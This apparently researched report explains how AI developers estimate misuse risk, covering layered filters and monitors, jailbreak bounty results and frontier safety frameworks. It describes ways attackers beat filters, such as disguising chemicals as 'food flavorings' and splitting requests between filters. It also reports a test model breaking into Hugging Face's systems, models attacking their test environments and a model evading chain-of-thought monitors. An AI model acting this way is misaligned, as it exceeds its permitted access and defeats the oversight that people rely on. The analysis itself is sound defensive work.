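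Auditors divide an amount of money among accounts. In the earlier example, the auditor could accept up to $750,000 of error in the invoices and set the same limit for inventory, even though the two limits total $1.5 million, well over materiality. This works because large errors are unlikely to turn up in every account at once, and because the auditor adds up the errors before signing the opinion.

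Safety engineers divide a frequency among safeguards, and they need a diagram of how the accident happens to see how the parts combine. Jackson and colleagues trace the method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study used event trees, which start from a problem such as a loss of coolant and branch each time a safety system works or fails. It also used fault trees, which start from the accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

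A fault tree connects failures with AND and OR gates. If an accident requires two independent failures, they go under an AND gate and the engineer multiplies their probabilities. If either failure is enough, they go under an OR gate and the engineer adds the probabilities, which is accurate enough when both are small. The aircraft limit described earlier is based on an OR gate, because any one of 100 conditions could cause a catastrophe.

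The choice of gate matters for AI because the failure rate of two filters depends on how they are combined. To save computing power, a developer may use a filter that needs little of it to screen every conversation and pass only the suspicious ones to a better filter. A dangerous conversation then gets through if either filter misses it. If the first filter misses 1% of dangerous conversations and the second misses 5% of those it receives, the pair misses about 6%. If both filters checked every conversation with the same miss rates, either could block it, and their failures were independent, the pair would miss only 0.05%.

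### When one trick beats two safeguards

Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to get an AI model's help with a weapon (the numbers in this example are invented). A filter misses 1% of the attempts. Monitoring, in which staff or software review conversations afterwards, misses 5% of the attempts that get past the filter. An attempt that both miss has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe.

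| Stage | Yearly number if monitoring misses 5% | Yearly number if the same trick beats both |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts that beat the filter | 10 | 10 |
| Attempts that also beat monitoring | 0.5 | 10 |
| Catastrophes | 0.005 | 0.1 |

The first result is one catastrophe in 200 years. A developer can also start with a limit and work backwards to the miss rates. To limit catastrophes to one in 1,000 years, the two miss rates multiplied together must be no more than one in 10,000. The developer could improve monitoring until it misses only 1%, or keep monitoring as it is and improve the filter until it misses 0.2%, whichever is cheaper.

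This calculation is valid only if monitoring misses 5% of the attempts that have already got past the filter. Those attempts may be unusually hard to spot. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got a model to refer to chemicals as "food flavorings". A reviewer who reads only the model's answers would see the same harmless-looking text as the filter did. If monitoring misses every attempt that gets past the filter, the rate is 20 times higher, at 0.1 a year, or one catastrophe in ten years.

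Engineers call it common-cause failure when a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. Even a partial overlap greatly raises the risk. Suppose that 10% of the attempts that beat the filter use a trick that also beats monitoring, and that monitoring misses 5% of the rest. Monitoring then misses 14.5% of the attempts that beat the filter, and the rate of catastrophe is 0.0145 a year, almost three times the original estimate. Perfect monitoring of the other 90% would lower the rate only to 0.01, so the developer would do better to work on the shared weakness.

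One remedy is to combine safeguards that fail for different reasons. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic compared a probe, which measures the model's internal activity while it writes, with filters that check the conversation's text. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attempts to bypass safeguards, the probe's scores correlated less with a text filter's scores than two text filters' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a text filter also stopped more attacks than combining two text filters, and took less computation. But the researchers trained the probe on much the same examples as the text filters, so a type of request missing from those examples might still get past both.

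### How well filters have performed

A jailbreak is a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, define a universal jailbreak as one that reliably works on the vast majority of questions in a field and produces detailed, specific answers. To defend against these, they used two AI filters, one for what the user writes and one for what the model answers. They trained both on examples written by another model from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content.

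They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of their prototype and invited 405 people to try, of whom about 183 actively took part. The testers tried to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 hours, none of the 113 reports had answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The most successful tester matched the unguarded model's detail on six questions at most. But the prototype was far too strict for real use, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai.

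A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, was much more practical. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to computing costs. However, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first generation of filters found one universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues also measured the layers in sequence, as an event tree requires. On a sample of prompts from the prototype's trial, 14% of attacks succeeded against a model with only its refusal training. That fell to 2% with the input filter and 0.5% with both filters. The output filter therefore missed about a quarter of the attacks that beat the input filter. A developer should use that figure when multiplying the layers' failure rates, even if the output filter misses far fewer attacks in general.

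In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues retested the earlier design and compared it with three successors. The first successor replaced the separate input and output filters with a single filter that checks both sides of a conversation. The other two use a first stage that takes little compute to select conversations for closer checking. The production version uses a probe as its first stage. The researchers counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

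| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One filter for both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty | 0.036% |
| Product version | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% |

The product version went through an estimated 1,736 hours of testing and adds only about 1% to computing costs. Its refusal rate comes from a month when the filter classified real traffic in the background.

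The results are encouraging but don't show that the product version is much harder to beat than the others. If we treat the attempts as independent, a system no better than the earlier design would produce at most one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. A system equal to the two-stage one would do so 48% of the time. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system using automated tools and a lot of effort, so a bounty that finds none is weak evidence about the strongest attackers.

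A developer also cannot use one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts as the filter's miss rate in the invented example, because a "serious attempt" there is a whole project, and a tester may send thousands of prompts while developing one attack. Hours of work are a better guide. The 1,736 hours equal about ten months of full-time work by one person, or one month by a team of ten, and the tester who found the high-risk jailbreak needed only 30 hours. A well-funded group could put in far more hours than that.

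Anthropic's newer results concern cyberattacks. SC Media reported that testers in a public bounty for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreaks, but they found two that worked on specific, simpler tasks. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 stated that the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Anthropic also accepts that probably no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks.

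### Why a universal jailbreak matters more than scattered misses

Imagine two filters that each miss 1% of dangerous requests. The first misses requests at random, while the second blocks everything except requests from the 1% of attackers who know a universal jailbreak. If a weapons project needs 20 detailed answers, an attacker facing the first filter would need about 2,000 requests, and nearly all of them would be blocked, giving monitors many chances to detect the attacker. An attacker who knows the universal jailbreak would need only 20 requests, and the second filter would block none of them.

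Sharma and colleagues give another reason to focus on universal jailbreaks. People without expertise can't easily check whether an answer is correct, so they need a method that works reliably. To estimate their filters' effect, Sharma and colleagues described a weapons project as a series of steps. Based on their most successful tester, they assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one. In a simplified version where partial answers are useless, the chance of getting through ten steps is 0.6%, and the chance of getting through 20 is about one in 27,000.

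These figures assume that the steps are independent and equally difficult, but the trial's results cast doubt on equal difficulty. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. A universal jailbreak would also undermine independence, since an attacker who got one answer would probably get the rest.

Scattered misses matter much more when one answer is enough to cause severe harm. A draft scale that Anthropic published for rating cyber jailbreaks takes this into account. One of its four criteria is how many different tasks a technique works on, partly because a broad technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack. But staff can raise the rating of a narrow jailbreak if a single output is dangerous enough, such as a newly discovered critical flaw in widely used software.

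### What stricter filters cost

Even with a refusal rate of 0.05%, a filter can refuse far more harmless requests than dangerous ones, because dangerous requests may be much rarer than that. If one request in a million is dangerous, the filter refuses about 500 harmless requests for every dangerous one it catches. The mistaken refusals also affect mainly people who work in sensitive fields. Sharma and colleagues found that their later filters refused chemistry questions noticeably more often than ordinary ones.

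Some of these refusals are deliberate. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still can't reach the most dangerous material. It calls this a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives an example of the trade-off. Amazon researchers had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

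Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost every biology question to a less capable model. Constantin's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) reported that harmless requests had triggered the safeguards and that some users' sessions had stopped partway through a task. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut these diversions by about 85%. The filter still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers can't use Fable 5 for much of their work. Legitimate and harmful uses can be hard to tell apart. For example, a scientist developing a live vaccine has to grow the same pathogen that an attacker might want.

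Anthropic gives such researchers, once vetted, a version with looser filters. This reduces the burden on them but adds another way to get dangerous help. In a fault tree, the two ways go under an OR gate, so the developer must add the risk that the vetting fails to the risk that the public filter fails.

### Safe components in an unsafe assembly

Safeguards that pass their own tests can still fail as a system. Brundage and colleagues call this "safe components, unsafe assembly". They note that a model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but still enable harm when software lets it use a series of tools over a long task. An auditor who tested only the chat would misjudge the risk, even if the chat results were accurate.

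Anthropic's earlier input filter checked only the question and its output filter checked only the answer, so an attacker could split the evidence between them. Each half could look harmless on its own, even to a filter that was working correctly. When one filter checked both halves together, the rate of high-risk jailbreaks per attempt fell by more than half.

Sharma and colleagues also received a report of what first looked like a universal jailbreak. The output filter had detected the harmful text, but a bug in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens (pieces of words) after the warning. In a test of the filter alone, this would have counted as a success.

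Brundage and colleagues warn that companies also change their systems after testing, for example by relaxing a filter's threshold or sending some users to a different model. A filter may also be missing from one route. Constantin reports that this happened with 133 million contractor exchanges at Anthropic (*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). If a filter misses 1% of attempts where it runs but is absent for 1% of all attempts, its overall miss rate is about 2%. An attacker who knows which route is unprotected can use that one.

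### Estimating the whole chain

Researchers have started to build models of AI misuse that cover the whole chain from an attacker's first attempt to the final harm. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that Murray and colleagues published in 2025, and which Barrett and colleagues applied to cyberattacks. Murray works at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk. The method has a few main steps:

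1. Choose scenarios that combine a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Use historical data to estimate the risk without AI.
3. Ask experts how a model's score on hacking tests would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success at each step and the damage they cause.
4. Turn the experts' estimates into probability distributions, then draw values from them many times to get a range for the expected yearly damage.

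Barrett and colleagues used two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and found that AI increased the risk across the types of attack they modelled. In some scenarios it made attackers more capable, and in others it let them attack more often or enabled less skilled people to attack.

Some of the expert estimates in this work come from language models standing in for human experts, because few people know both AI and the relevant kind of attack. Jackson and colleagues cite research in which such estimates were coherent and closely correlated with those of human experts, but nobody has shown that they are accurate in absolute terms. Asking AI models to estimate the danger of AI models is also circular, especially if a more capable model could bias its answers.

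The range of results can be very wide. Suppose each of the four numbers in the invented example has a 90% range from a third of its value to three times its value. If the errors are independent and roughly log-normal, the result's 90% range is a factor of nine in each direction, from about 0.0006 to 0.045 catastrophes a year. If the errors all go the same way, perhaps because the experts share a mistaken view of AI, the factor is 81, and the range runs from about 0.00006 to 0.4. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that combining several weak sources of evidence might at least give the right order of magnitude.

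Bayesian networks, which Jackson and colleagues also discuss, can represent common-cause failure. A researcher can give monitoring one miss rate for disguised attacks and another for undisguised ones, but finding all the numbers is difficult. If the chance that monitoring fails depends on ten yes-or-no factors, a full table needs 1,024 probabilities, and there may be little data for any of them.

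A rough model can still help a developer choose between safeguards. In the version of the invented example where 10% of the filter's misses also get past monitoring, halving the filter's miss rate lowers the yearly risk from 0.0145 to about 0.007, provided the overlap stays at 10%. Halving monitoring's 5% miss rate lowers it only to about 0.012. Improving the filter would still be the better choice at 100 or 10,000 attempts a year, because the number of attempts affects both options equally.

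## Capability thresholds and acceptable risk in company frameworks

A developer whose risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of nine, or even 81, cannot credibly promise to keep catastrophes to fewer than one every 1,000 years. The leading AI developers have generally avoided such promises. Their frontier safety frameworks describe in words how safe a model must be, and someone at the company decides whether a particular model qualifies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, counts twelve developers with such policies and describes their purpose as keeping risk "at an acceptable level".

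### From a threshold to a decision

The usual sequence is easiest to follow in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI first decides which dangers to track, currently biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A danger qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", which excludes harms that people could notice and correct in time. This last condition is close to the test given earlier for errors that need their own limit.

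Each danger has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route "with no ready precedent". In biology, a High model meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training create a known threat. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could carry out the whole process without human help.

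OpenAI then follows these steps:

1. Staff test a version of the model that rarely refuses, to find out what an attacker might get from it.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold.
3. If it has, staff list the ways the harm could happen and choose safeguards against each. They also choose a way to measure how well each safeguard works and a level it must reach.
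4. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. What it is judging is residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards.
5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The level in step 3 resembles a tolerable deviation rate, since it limits how often one safeguard may fail. Step 4 has no such limit. Suppose one member of the group would accept a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people, while another would accept no more than a 0.01% chance. The first is tolerating 50 expected deaths a year and the second 0.5, yet both could say that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. Auditors also have no official number for "reasonable assurance", but they do set a number for materiality, and "reasonable assurance" only describes how sure they must be that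 errors are below it. OpenAI's phrase specifies neither how sure the group must be nor how much risk is acceptable.

Google DeepMind follows a similar sequence. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model, to check that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. Like "sufficiently", "manageable" is open to interpretation.

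### Risk tiers and safety margins

The European Union has pushed developers to be more explicit through its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must set measurable risk tiers or other acceptance criteria for each major risk, justify them, and allow a safety margin. They may go ahead with a model only if they find the risk acceptable on that basis. The companies still choose the criteria and the size of the margin.

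OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Code and California's law. When OpenAI (2026) announced it in May, the company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The two documents define those risks differently. The newer one uses California's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so an incident that killed 500 people would count under it but fall short of the "thousands" in the older one.

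OpenAI's newer framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down, and OpenAI calls most of the tiers for it exploratory. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI describes the tiers as measurable, but the published descriptions use words such as "substantial" and "meaningful" and give no test scores or probabilities. The tiers also describe what a model can do, so a developer could place a model in the right tier and still have no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

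Part of the safety margin comes from OpenAI treating a test result as a lower bound on a model's ability, because users may later find better ways to draw that ability out. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

This precaution makes sense because the tests are better at clearing a model than at proving it dangerous. Suppose 10 of 100 models have crossed a threshold, and a test flags 95% of those 10 and 30% of the other 90. About 37 models will be flagged, 27 of them wrongly. A developer that treats every flagged model as dangerous will add unnecessary safeguards to those 27, but will miss only about one dangerous model for every 200 models tested. If the missed model could help cause an epidemic, the extra safeguards are probably justified.

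Performance materiality has a similar purpose, but an auditor who sets it at 75% of materiality has stated the size of the margin. The size of OpenAI's margin depends on how much evidence its staff need before they rule out that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI also presents the precaution as an example of what it has done, without promising to do it every time.

The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer in the scale of training between a model and the next threshold. In a review a year later, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It replaced the figure with a general requirement to estimate informally how further training would affect a model. A precise margin is of little use to a developer that can't measure it, but the change makes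 it harder for outsiders to tell when the margin is too thin.

OpenAI's newer framework also requires a written justification for accepting a risk, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate it. This requirement could be more useful than the tiers. For example, if a decision to release a model depended on nobody having found a universal jailbreak, finding one would be a clear reason to reconsider.

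### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

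Under the recommendations for the industry, a developer should be able to make, for each capability threshold, a "strong argument" that the model will not lead to a certain kind of catastrophe.

| A model that can… | The developer should argue strongly that… | What Anthropic says about its own safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Expects to meet the recommendation continuously, without a guarantee |
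| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Attackers, including well-funded ones, will not become significantly more likely to cause one | Plans protections at least as strong as those for known weapons, covering more uses |
| Plausibly carry out sabotage from a position of trust | The model will not irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe | Expects to meet the recommendation continuously, without a guarantee |
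| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Users, company insiders and the model itself are all unlikely to cause one | Lists projects on security, monitoring and alignment, without a guarantee |

The gap between the last two columns is widest for new weapons. Anthropic recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past reliably. Anthropic itself plans to extend the protections it already has for known weapons, but it does not say it expects these to meet the recommendation.

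A standard that a company does not commit to meeting is not really a risk acceptance criterion, but it can still help outsiders. Anthropic promises to report whether it believes it has crossed each threshold and, where relevant, whether it is meeting the recommended standard, so readers can see any shortfall if Anthropic assesses itself accurately.

"Significantly more likely" also needs interpretation. In the earlier example of 20 groups trying to build a weapon, a model that raised each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.125% added about half a percentage point to the risk of an attack. One assessor could call the increase insignificant because each group would still almost certainly fail, while another could call it significant because each group's chance had risen by a quarter. The standard concerns how much more dangerous each attacker becomes, so it would not necessarily be stricter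 for 200 groups than for 20.

Anthropic is much more precise about some of its capability thresholds. It would consider the threshold for automated AI research met if its models could fully replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI doubled the overall rate of AI progress. These figures help determine when the company must make a strong argument, but not how strong it has to be.

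### Weighing the risk against the benefits

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. For each threat, staff analyse the risk that remains after safeguards. They then explain whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks (a "risk-benefit determination"). The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision.

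This brings back the offsetting that causes trouble when one failure can be catastrophic. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model adds a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million people, and speeds up medical research enough to save 5,000 lives a year. The expected loss is 1,000 lives a year, 4,000 fewer than the research saves. If the research saved ten times as many lives, the same reasoning would permit about ten times as much risk of an epidemic, just as materiality rises with profit.

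Anthropic can reasonably reply that the people the research would save are also members of the public, and that they would die if the model were withheld. Every release of a capable model carries some risk, so a company that refused to consider benefits could never justify a release. British nuclear operators also weigh costs against safety, but ALARP allows this only when the risk is below an upper limit. Anthropic sets no such limit that applies in all circumstances.

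The benefits are also easier to estimate than the risks. Researchers can count patients treated and papers published, but the estimated probability of an epidemic might be wrong by a factor of 100. In the example, if the true probability were ten times the estimate, the net saving of 4,000 lives would become a net loss of 5,000. The company also earns revenue from releasing the model, which is a good reason to have somebody else check both estimates.

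### Absolute risk and marginal risk

Anthropic says it separates its plans from its recommendations because of competition. It argues that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace. The developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models, which might make the world less safe. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

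The argument rests on marginal risk rather than absolute risk, which includes everything the model could contribute to, whatever other companies do. In the 20-group example, suppose two developers each offer an unguarded model that doubles every group's chance of success, and using both gives no extra help. The chance that at least one group succeeds rises from 2.0% to 3.9%. If either developer withdrew its model, the groups would use the other one and the risk would stay at 3.9%. Each developer can truthfully report that its marginal risk is zero, although together they have added 1.9 percentage points.

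Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the Risk Report. When Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, it must explain how the comparison affected its decision and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The company can still justify going ahead by arguing that its model adds little risk, but these rules make it harder to rely on that argument without disclosing it.

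Anthropic also makes some commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all the other developers at that level can make such an argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither commitment covers the case where several companies are close together and one has poor safeguards. In that case Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing. It also expects to often lack the information to tell which case applies.

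OpenAI has a narrower provision that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The last condition prevents two companies from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because neither could make its safeguards weaker than the other's. But the company with the weakest safeguards still determines how far the others may lower theirs. If OpenAI's filter missed 1% of serious attempts and a competitor's missed 20%, OpenAI could let its own miss rate rise to 15% and satisfy that condition. It might also satisfy the condition on overall risk, since attackers could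 already use the competitor's model.

Both companies use fixed baselines for some thresholds. OpenAI measures help with known biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing a world with the model to one where the best AI models are those of 2023. A new model can therefore meet the threshold even if last year's model could do the same things. The baseline changes only at the next stage, when OpenAI's advisory group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and considers the risk from other companies' models.

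### What OpenAI did when a model reached Critical

In summer 2026, OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold for the first time. Its Preparedness Framework required it to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

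On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*). A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

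An unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. A safety margin is supposed to allow for this mistake, but OpenAI's precaution of assuming the worst works only when staff suspect that a model may be near a threshold.

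OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new rules. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered.

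OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm from release. It released the model two days later, initially limiting the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers.

The evidence mostly compared Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tried to get around the models' safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Researchers also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

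These large improvements don't show that the remaining risk is acceptable. An attacker whose requests succeeded 8.5% of the time would need about 12 attempts on average if each were independent, though filters and monitoring might stop some of them. When no attacks succeed in testing, the upper limit on the true success rate depends on the number of tests. By the rule of three, 300 tests without a successful attack would put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, and only for tasks like those tested.

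OpenAI's monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts, had also become a less reliable safeguard. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI noted that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitors, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. This is a fair reason to think sabotage less likely, but it means OpenAI relies more on the model behaving well and less on being able to detect when it doesn't.

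OpenAI followed parts of its framework well. It acted on a suspicion 25 days before it confirmed the threshold, and it delayed expensive work. But it did not halt all development, though it could argue that the framework required a halt only until it had specified the safeguards, which it did in August. It also wrote the stricter requirements during the same weeks it was judging whether Astra met them. OpenAI would therefore struggle to persuade anyone that the requirements were independent of the outcome, as would an auditor who chose a tolerable deviation rate after seeing some of the results.

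Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. On September 28, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives early guidelines for the safety documentation it thinks developers should need before continuing frontier training. The company wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify these guidelines. On November 18, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release. It does not appear to have published the expected replacement for the Preparedness Framework by early December.

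### The case for verbal standards

Developers have good reasons to avoid detailed rules written years in advance. Anthropic used to attach a list of required controls to each future level of capability and found this too rigid. For example, a 2024 rule requiring separate filters for questions and answers would have made it harder to adopt the single filter, described earlier, that later did better. Anthropic now asks for a strong argument instead, which lets developers use the best safeguards available at the time.

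A numerical limit on risk would not become outdated in the same way, since one catastrophe in 1,000 years means the same thing whatever safeguards exist. But such a limit is hard to apply when risk estimates are weak. If a company can't tell whether a model's risk is one catastrophe in 100 years or one in 10,000, it can't use a limit of one in 1,000 to decide whether to release the model. The debate can then move from whether the safeguards are good enough to whose estimate to use, with no gain in safety.

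There is also a case for promising less. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post written alongside Anthropic's February rewrite, notes that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. But the policy had seemed like a binding promise. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI concludes that honesty about these constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and considers the overall effect uncertain.

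### Discretion and moving thresholds

Verbal standards give much power to whoever interprets them, and at these companies that is usually management. In an audit, management prepares the accounts and an outside auditor decides whether they are materially misstated. At OpenAI, by contrast, company leaders make up the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI's leadership can overrule it.

Anthropic thinks third parties should decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate. For now, it requires an outside review of a Risk Report only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. In a full review, the reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their disagreements but can't block a release.

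Companies can also change a threshold as their models approach it. In 2024, Anthropic decided that its original threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help would trigger further testing instead of stronger safeguards. In 2026, it revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July, and its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May.

The July revision is a good example because the reasoning is public. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI tools, but the tools kept it at the usual rate. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, even though the tools would have had a dramatic effect. It argued that the threshold was meant to detect progress that feeds on itself and accelerates, whereas in this case the trend might just continue. The clarification is sensible, but it means that a model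 could account for half of AI progress without triggering the recommended safeguards.

When a company changes a threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether the change corrects a mistake or just suits the company. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, which helps. But on February 10, 2026, it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of this threshold, and that ruling this out took more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. It had concluded in the meantime that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold, but it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. The policy would have required something close to that report if the model had crossed, so the uncertainty did lead to some extra caution.

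In an assessment published in December 2025, SaferAI scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The median score was 18%, and a company that combined the best practices found in any of the twelve would have scored 52%. Risk tolerance was one of the weakest areas, because companies generally did not quantify how much risk they would accept.

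The scores measure what companies wrote, so a low score doesn't prove that a company's models are dangerous. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The new OpenAI document adds tiers and a stated role for safety margins, which the older one lacked, but it still doesn't state an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

Companies could make their verbal standards firmer without first working out how to estimate that probability. OpenAI already requires a level of effectiveness for each safeguard, but *Path to Astra* reports the 91.5% refusal rate without stating what rate was required. If the company had announced a minimum on August 7, outsiders could have seen that Astra met a 90% requirement, or asked why OpenAI released the model despite its missing a 95% one.

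## Safety cases and the chance that the argument is wrong

OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate for Astra measures how often the model erred in testing. To justify releasing the model, the company also has to explain why the remaining 8.5% is tolerable, what else would stop an attacker, and whether real attackers resemble its testers. A safety case puts these explanations in writing, so readers can judge the argument separately from the error rate.

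Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Carmakers, hospitals and managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them too.

### A short safety case about weapons

Suppose a developer wants to release a chatbot that knows a lot of biology. The top claim of its safety case is that, over the next year, the chatbot will not significantly raise the chance that people with basic technical training carry out a mass-casualty attack. Each supporting sub-claim has its own evidence and depends on an assumption.

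| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker needs help that the filter should block | Biologists' list of the steps that beginners find hardest | The list is complete |
| The filter blocks nearly all requests for that help | 1,700 hours of attempts by paid testers, with no universal jailbreak | Real attackers are no more skilled or patient than the testers |
| Nobody can reach the model without the filter | An inspection of every known route into the system | The company knows every route |

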